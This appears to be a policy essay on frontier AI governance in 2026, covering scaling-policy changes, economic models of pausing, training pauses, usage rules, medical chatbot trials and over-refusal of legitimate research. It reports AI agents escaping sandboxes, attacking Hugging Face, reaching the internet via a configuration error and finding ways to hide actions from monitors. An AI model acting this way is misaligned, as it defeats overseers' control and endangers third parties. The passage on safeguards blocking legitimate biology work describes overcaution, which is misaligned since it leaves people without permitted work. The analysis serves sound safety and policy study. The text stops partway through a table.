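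The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment if a model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The pledge applied regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It still publishes the protections it thinks the whole industry needs, but it no longer promises to adopt all of them alone.

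GovAI concluded that being honest about these limits was better than retaining a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among Anthropic decisions that he thought conflicted with its stated concern for safety. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with a list of costly precautions, including strict filters on biology and the delayed release of Mythos.

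Anthropic can still pause voluntarily. Mathur reports that in November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But a promise matters most when keeping it would be very expensive, and a voluntary delay doesn't show what the company would do in that situation.

The new policy also allows Anthropic to justify releasing a risky model partly by arguing that competitors' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic must then compare its safeguards with theirs and explain the benefits of the release, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve. This process is stricter than the one for an ordinary release, but small risks could still add up if every company used the same argument. A law that applied to all of them would remove much of the reason for using that argument.

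### What the tests can't settle

Developers must decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, even though test results are often uncertain. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. So it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

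OpenAI also strengthened its controls on Astra as a precaution before confirming the Critical rating. Treating an uncertain result as positive makes sense when a mistake could be catastrophic. But it also means developers will sometimes restrict a harmless model, and this will happen more often as models improve and fewer are clearly below the threshold.

Anthropic also acknowledges in its August report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz writes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. So outside reviewers can find weaknesses in the evidence without changing the decision.

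Experts may disagree even about a single danger. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological weapons from the US National Academies of Sciences and the research organisation RAND. Both found that AI couldn't yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. But the National Academies studied mainly specialised design tools and saw less urgency, while RAND studied general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance. A regulator could set a very different threshold depending on which report it relied on.

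### Who gets privileged access

Even with a well-chosen threshold, someone must still decide who can use a model above it. Large companies are easier to approve because they have security departments, lawyers and a reputation to lose. Giving them access can also protect many people, since a company that repairs widely used software makes it safer for all its users. This early access may or may not help defenders, but it clearly gives the chosen companies an advantage over smaller competitors that have to wait.

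Customers could appeal to an independent body if a developer refused them access, and developers could publish their criteria and the number of applicants they reject. Both measures would make favouritism easier to detect, but they would take time, and publishing very detailed criteria could help attackers pretend to qualify.

A developer's own staff may have the most privileged access, because internal tools are often less restricted than customer products. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should prevent even their chief executives from bypassing the rules on use. It plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for insider misconduct, but it doesn't promise to follow its own recommendation if other companies don't.

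## What a delay costs and what it buys

Economists have modelled the choice between faster progress and lower risk, and the best course ranges from stopping at once to speeding up, depending on their assumptions. Developers also interrupted their own work several times in 2026, which gives a little direct evidence about short delays.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. Suppose advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a yearly rate *g*, but each year of using it carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. Consumption per person then rises from *c₀* to *c₀*e^(*gT*), and the chance of survival is e^(−*δT*). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after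 which survivors consume the same amount every year.

Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*.

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss from extinction, and the right side is the gain from growth. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so *v*(*c*) is now about 6. As people get richer, *v*(*c*) rises, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop once *v*(*c*) reaches *g*/*δ*.

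How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so consumption can only raise well-being up to a limit.

Jones considers a case with 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, though he admits that he made up the risk figure. Under these assumptions, society should run the AI until *v*(*c*) has risen from 6 to 10. With *γ* = 1, *v*(*c*) rises with the natural logarithm of consumption, so people have to become e⁴, or about 55, times richer. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

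With *γ* = 2, the formula becomes *v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1, counting today's consumption as 1. It reaches 10 when *c* is 1.57, after only four and a half years and at a 4% risk of extinction. So two people who agree about the growth and the danger but choose different values of *γ* can disagree about whether to stop after four and a half years or 40. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5. The value of life is already above 5, so society should not run the AI at all under either value of *γ*.

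The choice depends on how much a person consumes. With *γ* = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a *v*(*c*) of only 2.5. At a 2% yearly risk, that person would want the AI to keep running, while the average American would want it off. Jones expects people in poor countries, and poorer people in rich ones, to be more willing to take the risk.

He also considers a single gamble, in which AI carries a risk of extinction at launch but none afterwards. The table shows the highest risk worth taking when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year.

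| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10%, and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slowly (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Faster still (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The figures for infinite consumption are low because well-being has a ceiling. With *γ* = 2, well-being today is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so unlimited wealth could justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%, if people would otherwise stay at today's level. Ordinary growth would bring them part of the way to the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

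This ceiling does not apply to longer lives. Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He also discounts future years by 1% a year, so a life is worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years without the medical gain and 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.01) = 67 with it. That gain justifies a 25% risk even if no one becomes richer. Bostrom's tolerance for risk also comes from longer lives. But if AI mainly brings wealth, a cautious society should accept a risk of only a few percent.

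Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption with *γ* = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations live longer too. I would not rely on the 91%, because it comes from a discount rate chosen so that the value of the long-lived future is close to infinite.

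Jones leaves out two things that would make a society more cautious. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many would consider extinction worse. He also leaves out safety work that could lower the risk during a delay, so his limits apply to cases where waiting would not make AI safer. He says that when such work is possible, delay may be best until the risk stops falling. An online follow-up, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option to pause. A correction to its code in August 2025 showed that some pause is best for certain values.

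### What society learns by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives a reason to delay adopting a new technology. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to cause a disaster, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

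If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > *pλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

*O* and *N* are the sector's output with the old and new technology, so the left side is what it gains by switching now. On the right, *p* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which such a disaster would strike, and *η* is the chance of getting stuck. The bracket is everything a stuck sector would lose from then on, including the old technology's output and any damage in excess of the new technology's output, where *d* is the damage per unit of output. The discount rate is *ρ*, and the old and new technologies improve at rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ.

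In the example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. If no disaster occurs, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. With these values, the formula gives the share of sectors that should have switched by each date.

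| Years without a disaster | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years when growth is slower and almost 60 when it is faster. A more capable technology warrants slower adoption because it does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them.

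This result depends on the damage being large. If a disaster would cost a sector less than the technology produces, the paradox disappears and faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner, though gradual adoption can still be worthwhile.

How society learns about a technology's harms matters even more for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would become apparent at the same rate whether one sector or all of them used the technology, so society learns simply as time passes. Some harms are discovered that way, for instance when researchers study a model in a laboratory. But a school may not discover that a chatbot harms learning until pupils have used it for a year. Where people learn mainly through use, they learn little from a complete halt and would learn more from a trial in a few sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman leave such experiments to later research.

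In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies left to themselves adopt a new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They show that keeping the most dangerous sectors closed to the technology for a time can do better than leaving every sector free to choose. The technology keeps improving while sectors hold back, so the model supports limits on risky uses more directly than a pause in training.

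### When speed lowers the total risk

Both these models assume that life without the new technology is safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops that assumption. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses already threaten civilisation, and halting technological development would not remove those threats. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, for example, the chance of surviving another thousand years is 37%.

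Let *A* be the level of technology and *δ*(*A*) the yearly risk at that level. The total risk added up over all time is

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) ÷ (speed of progress at *A*) d*A*,

and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−*X*). Speed appears in the denominator because a civilisation that moves twice as fast spends half as long at each dangerous level. If later technology eventually makes the world safe, faster progress reduces the total risk. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

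As people get richer, they give up consumption for safety more readily, for the same reason that *v*(*c*) rises in Jones's model. Risk can therefore be expected to rise while a society is poor and fall once it can afford precautions. In a numerical example with a current risk of 0.1% a year, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-run survival slightly, from about 65% to 65.7%.

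The argument changes if the danger comes from inventing things rather than from having them. Imagine a stretch of progress that takes 20 years and carries a risk of 0.5% a year, or about 10% in all. What happens when progress doubles in speed depends on how the yearly risk responds:

- If it stays at 0.5%, the total falls to about 5%, because the stretch takes only 10 years.
- If it doubles, the total stays at about 10%.
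- If it quadruples, the total rises to nearly 20%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good safety policy can make speed help in more cases, but they do not claim that it always does. Much of the danger from frontier AI seems to arise while companies develop and test new systems, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If the same number of evaluators had to check twice as many models a year, each model would get half the scrutiny, and the yearly risk could more than double. If better models also sped up safety work, the risk might rise much less.

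The result also applies to speeding up technology as a whole. If only AI speeds up, precautions may not keep pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival drops to zero. They say their findings are not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

In the 2025 revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A society growing more slowly than that can become both richer and safer by speeding up. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one against slowing only the most advanced AI while vaccines, computer security and safety research continue.

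### Whether people are waiting for better models

In all three models, a technology produces benefits as soon as society uses it. In practice, the benefits arrive later because companies have to buy an AI model, connect it to their systems, train staff and change how they work, and a new drug has to pass clinical trials. Delaying frontier development loses less of the benefit if these steps are the main bottleneck.

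A growth forecast gives a rough upper bound on what a delay could cost the economy. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a 2023 forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to yearly US growth up to 2040. If a one-year delay at the frontier pushed that whole boost back by a year, output would be roughly 0.6% to 3.6% lower than without the delay until the economy caught up. In a $30 trillion economy, that is between $180 billion and about $1.1 trillion a year. But the boost also depends on companies making fuller use of models they already have, which they could still do during a frontier delay.

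After GPT-6 Cyber found security flaws in software in 2026, maintainers still had to review them, accept the repairs and send those to users. The last step can take a long time. The developers of Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, fixed a flaw in February without knowing that it was a security hole, and did not release a new version at the time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's agents later discovered that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems.

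Brotli's users didn't have an updated version, and no improvement in AI could have delivered it to them. But a capable model found out why the update was urgent. Better models and faster delivery both helped, so frontier models still matter when delivery is slow.

When companies adopt a model slowly, the cost of delaying its release is spread over several years, but the total is no smaller if adoption takes just as long after the late release. Suppose a model would save companies $100 million a year once all of them used it, with adoption spreading evenly over five years. Releasing it six months late would cost them only $7.5 million in the first year, but the loss would eventually reach $50 million, the same as if every company had adopted it on the first day.

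People lose less from a delay when they can use the extra time. A hospital that is still installing last year's model may not be ready for the next one anyway. A company can retrain its staff on an older model during the delay and then adopt the new one faster. Programmers and security researchers, who can switch models in an afternoon, lose more, as do scientists working on problems that no existing model can solve.

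AI can cause harm before it is widely adopted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, and criminals can use AI without training staff or getting regulatory approval. Where benefits spread slowly and dangers appear during development, a short delay sacrifices little benefit in the near term and may prevent harm immediately. This is probably the strongest economic argument for brief pauses at the frontier. It does not justify delays of many years, which would eventually hold back even the slowest adopters.

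### What the interruptions of 2026 cost

When the US government withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, customers lost tools they were already using, and any business that had built a product on them had to find a replacement or wait. Fable 5 later returned. Of that year's interruptions, the withdrawal harmed users most visibly, although it affected finished models and did not require anyone to stop training.

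In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). For two weeks, it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, so the pause did not keep them waiting long. The new monitoring still uses extra computing power.

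In September, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Customers could apparently keep using the models already on sale during the pause.

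OpenAI used those days to have teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. They could use these to escape, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. The company patched the software, tightened its network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

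METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified this.

Two other interruptions were narrower. Anthropic paused some of its training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. This slows work on particular skills but takes nothing away from existing customers. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so users missed out on a new model. Nobody outside the company can say how useful it would have been or how much damage it would have done.

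OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. If each day of pause delayed later models by a day, users would get them 25 days late. The actual delay could be shorter, because researchers can prepare data and plan experiments while training is paused, or longer, if restarting takes time or the new restrictions slow later work. Measuring it would require knowing when OpenAI would have released each model without the pauses, and no such schedule is public.

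The safety gain is just as hard to measure. The flaws were real, and Brotli's users benefited from the search for them. But a separate review by METR and Redwood also found flaws, so developers can discover some flaws without stopping everything. The pause may have mattered mainly because it kept capable agents from exploiting the flaws while OpenAI fixed them. Nobody can tell whether those agents would have caused another incident if OpenAI had carried on training.

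These pauses also provide little evidence about a long one. Eleven days was enough to patch software and cut off internet access. The year or two that Amodei wants would go towards the harder problem of building models that do not try to escape, and researchers cannot use the time it took to repair a sandbox to estimate how long that would take.

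## What rules on use prevent and what they forgo

A rule on use bans or restricts one purpose and leaves the model available for others, whereas a pause or a delayed release keeps the model from everyone. A limit on capability removes a skill whatever the user wants it for. For example, a nursing student and a patient with kidney disease might both ask for the maximum dose of a painkiller. The student is studying, but the patient may be about to take the drug. Under a limit on capability, the model would answer neither of them. A rule on use can allow the model to answer the student and require a professional to check its answer to the patient.

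Rules on use should therefore sacrifice less benefit, but they work only if someone can find out what an answer is for.

### Three providers' policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans some purposes, such as designing weapons, and sets conditions on others. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. If a customer uses Anthropic's model Claude to diagnose someone or recommend a treatment, a qualified person must review the result before anyone relies on it, and the customer must tell the patient that AI was involved. These conditions don't apply to general information about an illness or to help understanding a diagnosis that a professional has already given.

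OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice for a particular person | Qualified reviewer, and disclosure that AI was involved | Anyone offering a tool for this must involve a licensed professional | No misleading claims of medical expertise |
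| Decisions about jobs, housing or insurance | Qualified reviewer and disclosure | Human review of high-stakes actions | Human supervision if the decision seriously harms someone's rights |
| Surveillance | No tracking of people without their consent | No real-time biometric identification in public places | No tracking of people without their consent |
| Exceptions | Adjusted terms for some government customers | Case-by-case approval, including for national security | Education, science, art, or a substantial public benefit |

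Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that are wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or approving care that a clinician has ordered. Unlike a wrong refusal, which can leave someone untreated, a wrongly approved claim costs the insurer money. The waiver saves reviewers' time where mistakes do the least harm to individuals.

From October 2025, OpenAI prohibited using its tools to provide tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional. The law firm Baker Donelson pointed out that people could still ask ChatGPT for such advice and the tool would work as before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* described terms like these as a way for developers to shift liability to users. A rule that changes who is to blame without changing the model's answers prevents little harm directly. The November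 2026 version narrows the rule on medical advice to people who build or offer tools for others, so someone asking about their own rash no longer appears to break it.

### Detecting a banned purpose

Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It notifies users who break the rules, may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders, and lets them appeal. Anthropic also monitors use, and can warn customers, slow their access or close their accounts.

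These systems are better at spotting dangerous content than forbidden purposes. Suppose a clinic's software sends Claude a list of symptoms and receives a likely diagnosis. Anthropic's policy allows this if a doctor checks the diagnosis, but forbids it if an app shows the diagnosis straight to the patient. The request and the answer may be identical in both cases. To tell the two apart, Anthropic would have to inspect the clinic's software, ask for records of the doctor's checks, or wait for a complaint.

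None of this monitoring works once a model's weights are public. The developer can still forbid certain uses in the licence, but to enforce it, the developer has to learn about a violation and then go to court.

A law on use applies more widely than a provider's policy. A state that bans unreviewed AI diagnoses can fine a clinic whichever model it runs, including a downloaded one. But inspectors need evidence of what the clinic did, and a law has little effect on someone who uses a model at home.

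### AI that advises health workers

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to check an officer's notes during the visit. A green signal means no concern, yellow means optional advice, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but can reject. The officer makes every decision, so this is the kind of tool that a rule requiring human review would allow.

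*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

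Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the tool more strictly in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI patients but only 9% of the others.

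The trial therefore didn't show that patients recovered better, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Its central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be roughly five fewer a day at Penda, where there are more than 1,000 visits a day. The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Some patients may have gained much more. A clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a child's illness she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

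Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool harmed patients, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases. The experts judged that 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Since most of the advice was sound, the officers seem to have erred mainly by disregarding it.

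A study in Kano, Nigeria, gives more reason for doubt. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had community health workers write a care plan for each patient and revise it after advice from a language model. A doctor then examined the same patient and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The advice never affected anyone's treatment. The study covered 660 visits in early 2025, and doctors rated the plans from 491 of them.

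The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. A model can make a plan look more complete without correcting what the health worker missed. This disagreement weakens Korom and colleagues' result, which also came from doctors reading notes.

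The health workers in Kano also followed only about a third of the model's recommendations, and were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. A rule that requires a human to approve AI advice may therefore prevent few mistakes unless that person can recognise bad advice. But a rule that requires a doctor amounts to a ban in places that have none. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues. Anthropic's more flexible definition of a qualified person covers anyone with relevant training or experience, plus a licence where the law requires one, so a Kenyan clinical officer could qualify.

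### Patients who ask a chatbot directly

The case for conditions is stronger when no professional is involved. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), researchers at Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used any source they liked.

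In a trial by Bean and colleagues, the models identified the right condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). The researchers concluded that people were better off with an online search or their own judgment.

One explanation is that patients don't know which details matter, whereas a doctor asks about them. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, doctors reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases from the referral letter and the patient's history alone. A chatbot that answers the first message without asking questions skips most of the history-taking.

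All three models are now old, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. But these models could already solve the scenarios alone, so more knowledge would not by itself close the gap. A newer chatbot that asks better questions might close it. In a randomised study from November 2025 to May 2026, Google compared an ordinary chatbot with AI agents that guide patients through preparing for a clinic visit (*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, 2026). This comparison can show whether structured questions help, but not whether patients do better with AI than without it. The agents also leave the diagnosis to a clinician.

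OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to the public in January 2026. Researchers at a New York hospital system tested it on 60 scenarios, in what Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It did well with strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent when a friend or relative in the scenario played down the symptoms.

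The 52% figure measures the chatbot's advice, not the harm it caused. The harm depends on what patients would have done otherwise, which the study didn't measure. Someone told to see a doctor within two days may die if they would otherwise have gone to hospital, but may benefit if they would have stayed at home for a week. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes the study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, as saying that "the need for these tools is real" because many people have limited access to care. OpenAI says the service "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", but that disclaimer doesn't ensure that people who need emergency care seek it.

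A ban on all health questions would prevent some of these errors, but it would also stop patients from asking what a diagnosis means or how a drug works. Many would use a search engine instead. The Oxford trial, which tested models from 2024, suggests they would lose little by doing so when judging symptoms. Others might download a model that follows no medical policy. A narrower rule would let the chatbot explain illnesses but require its developer to show, in tests with real users, that it reliably tells people to go to hospital in an emergency.

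### Therapy by chatbot

An Illinois law of August 2025 comes close to banning AI therapy. It forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for some supporting tasks such as analysing recorded sessions. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

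The best-known evidence of the benefits such a ban could block is a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for mental health treatment. In the trial, reported in March 2025, they randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or stay on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, and symptoms of anxiety by an average of 31% among users with anxiety. Both improvements were larger than those in the waiting-list group.

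Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make it look more effective than it is, because people who are waiting know they aren't being treated. The trial also doesn't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist, or that a general chatbot would work at all. The researchers had trained Therabot on therapeutic conversations written for the purpose, and staff watched the exchanges and stepped in when a participant seemed to be in danger or the chatbot gave a bad answer.

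A company could not offer the tested version of Therabot as therapy in Illinois, because it talks to patients itself. People who can't afford a therapist would lose a treatment with some evidence behind it. They could still talk about their depression to a general chatbot that isn't sold as therapy, but it is less clear how far the law applies to those conversations. The ban may protect people from untested therapy apps while pushing some of them towards chatbots with even less supervision.

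In both medicine and therapy, the trials support allowing use with conditions over a ban or unrestricted use, although the margin is small. Supervised tools have caused no detected harm in the trials and may help a little, while lay people using chatbots alone gained nothing in the Oxford trial. Therabot helped people directly, but staff were watching. It would be sensible to require a reviewer who can recognise bad advice or, for tools that talk to patients directly, a successful trial and staff who can intervene. Nearly all this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, so regulators should be ready to relax the conditions if newer trials go better.

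### Intimate images, dismissals and weapons

The EU's AI Act has banned several uses since February 2025. They include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, predicting from someone's personality or profile alone whether they will commit a crime, and reading employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The benefits lost are mostly small, because employers can still ask staff how they feel and police can still investigate on the basis of evidence. Live facial recognition in public is a harder case because it can help police find a missing child, so the Act allows it for a few such purposes under strict conditions.

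OpenAI's policy now contains bans very similar to the EU's, and its customers have to follow them outside the EU too. An organisation that wants to do these things elsewhere can look for a provider with looser terms or run an open model, but inside the EU the use would still be illegal.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. These images can humiliate their victims and expose them to blackmail, and banning them forgoes almost nothing of value. The main drawback is that filters may block people from making lawful sexual images by mistake. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already prohibited non-consensual images, so the law matters most for companies that sell apps for making them. Determined users can still run an image model on their own computer, which has been possible since Stability AI published the weights of Stable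 Diffusion in 2022. But a teenager who would have used a cheap app to make a fake nude of a classmate may not go to that trouble.

California's ban on dismissal decided by AI alone protects workers from losing their jobs because of an error that no person checked. Employers lose little, since they can still use AI to assess performance as long as a manager makes the final decision. The rule applies whatever software they use, so they can't avoid it by switching to a more permissive model. But they could tell a manager to approve every recommendation without reading it. The health workers in Kano were trying to choose well and still did little better than chance. A manager with 200 dismissals to approve would probably do worse, unless the employer also provides enough time to review them and the authority to refuse.

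Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed about who should set the limits on military use of Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It argued that AI could turn scattered personal data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that elected governments and the law, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate.

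In February 2026 the department designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain (ConductAtlas, *Change record*, 2026). It then stood to lose much more than the two banned uses. A rule against autonomous weapons doesn't stop the military from using Claude to translate documents or plan repairs, but a department that stops buying Claude loses it for those jobs too. Contractors could also lose business if they kept using Claude.

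The department could replace Anthropic, and OpenAI reached an agreement to supply it at about the same time. OpenAI's current written policy also sets limits, requiring approval for national security work, human judgment over the use of force, and compliance with its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance. But outsiders can't check how OpenAI applies those limits on classified systems, and the department could also run an open model with no supplier to object. Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of uses it considered dangerous, but only a law could forbid those uses whichever model the department chose.

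## How much legitimate work safeguards block

Providers of hosted models enforce many of their rules through automatic refusals. These are quick and need no human reviewer, but the software usually has only the text of a conversation to go on, so it also blocks some legitimate work. Most users rarely notice this, but biologists notice it much more. The developer of one of the best models of 2026 said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

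### How a model comes to refuse

A request can fail at three points. The model may decline it, because its developer trained it on examples of requests to refuse. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, may block the request or cut off the answer partway through. Or the provider may act against the account, for example by suspending it.

Benchmarks often combine blocks by an input classifier and refusals by the model itself in a single refusal rate. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) separated them by sending 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six models. Anthropic's input classifier stopped 794 of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model declined another 790. The classifier stopped none of those sent to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company. To reduce false refusals, a developer may therefore have to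 retrain the model, the classifier or both.

Account checks can use evidence that doesn't appear in any single request. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a group who got around geographic restrictions and hid the purpose of their biology work. Anthropic cut them off without knowing whether they meant to make a weapon. If they didn't, Anthropic stopped legitimate research, though their evasions gave it more reason for suspicion than a few technical words would have.

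### Why rare attackers cause many false alarms

The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks, and the miss rate is the share of malicious requests that it lets through. A classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the provider blocks everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false refusals.

Even a low false refusal rate affects many people, because nearly all requests are legitimate. A hypothetical provider might receive 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious.

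| Filter | False refusal rate | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked for each one caught |
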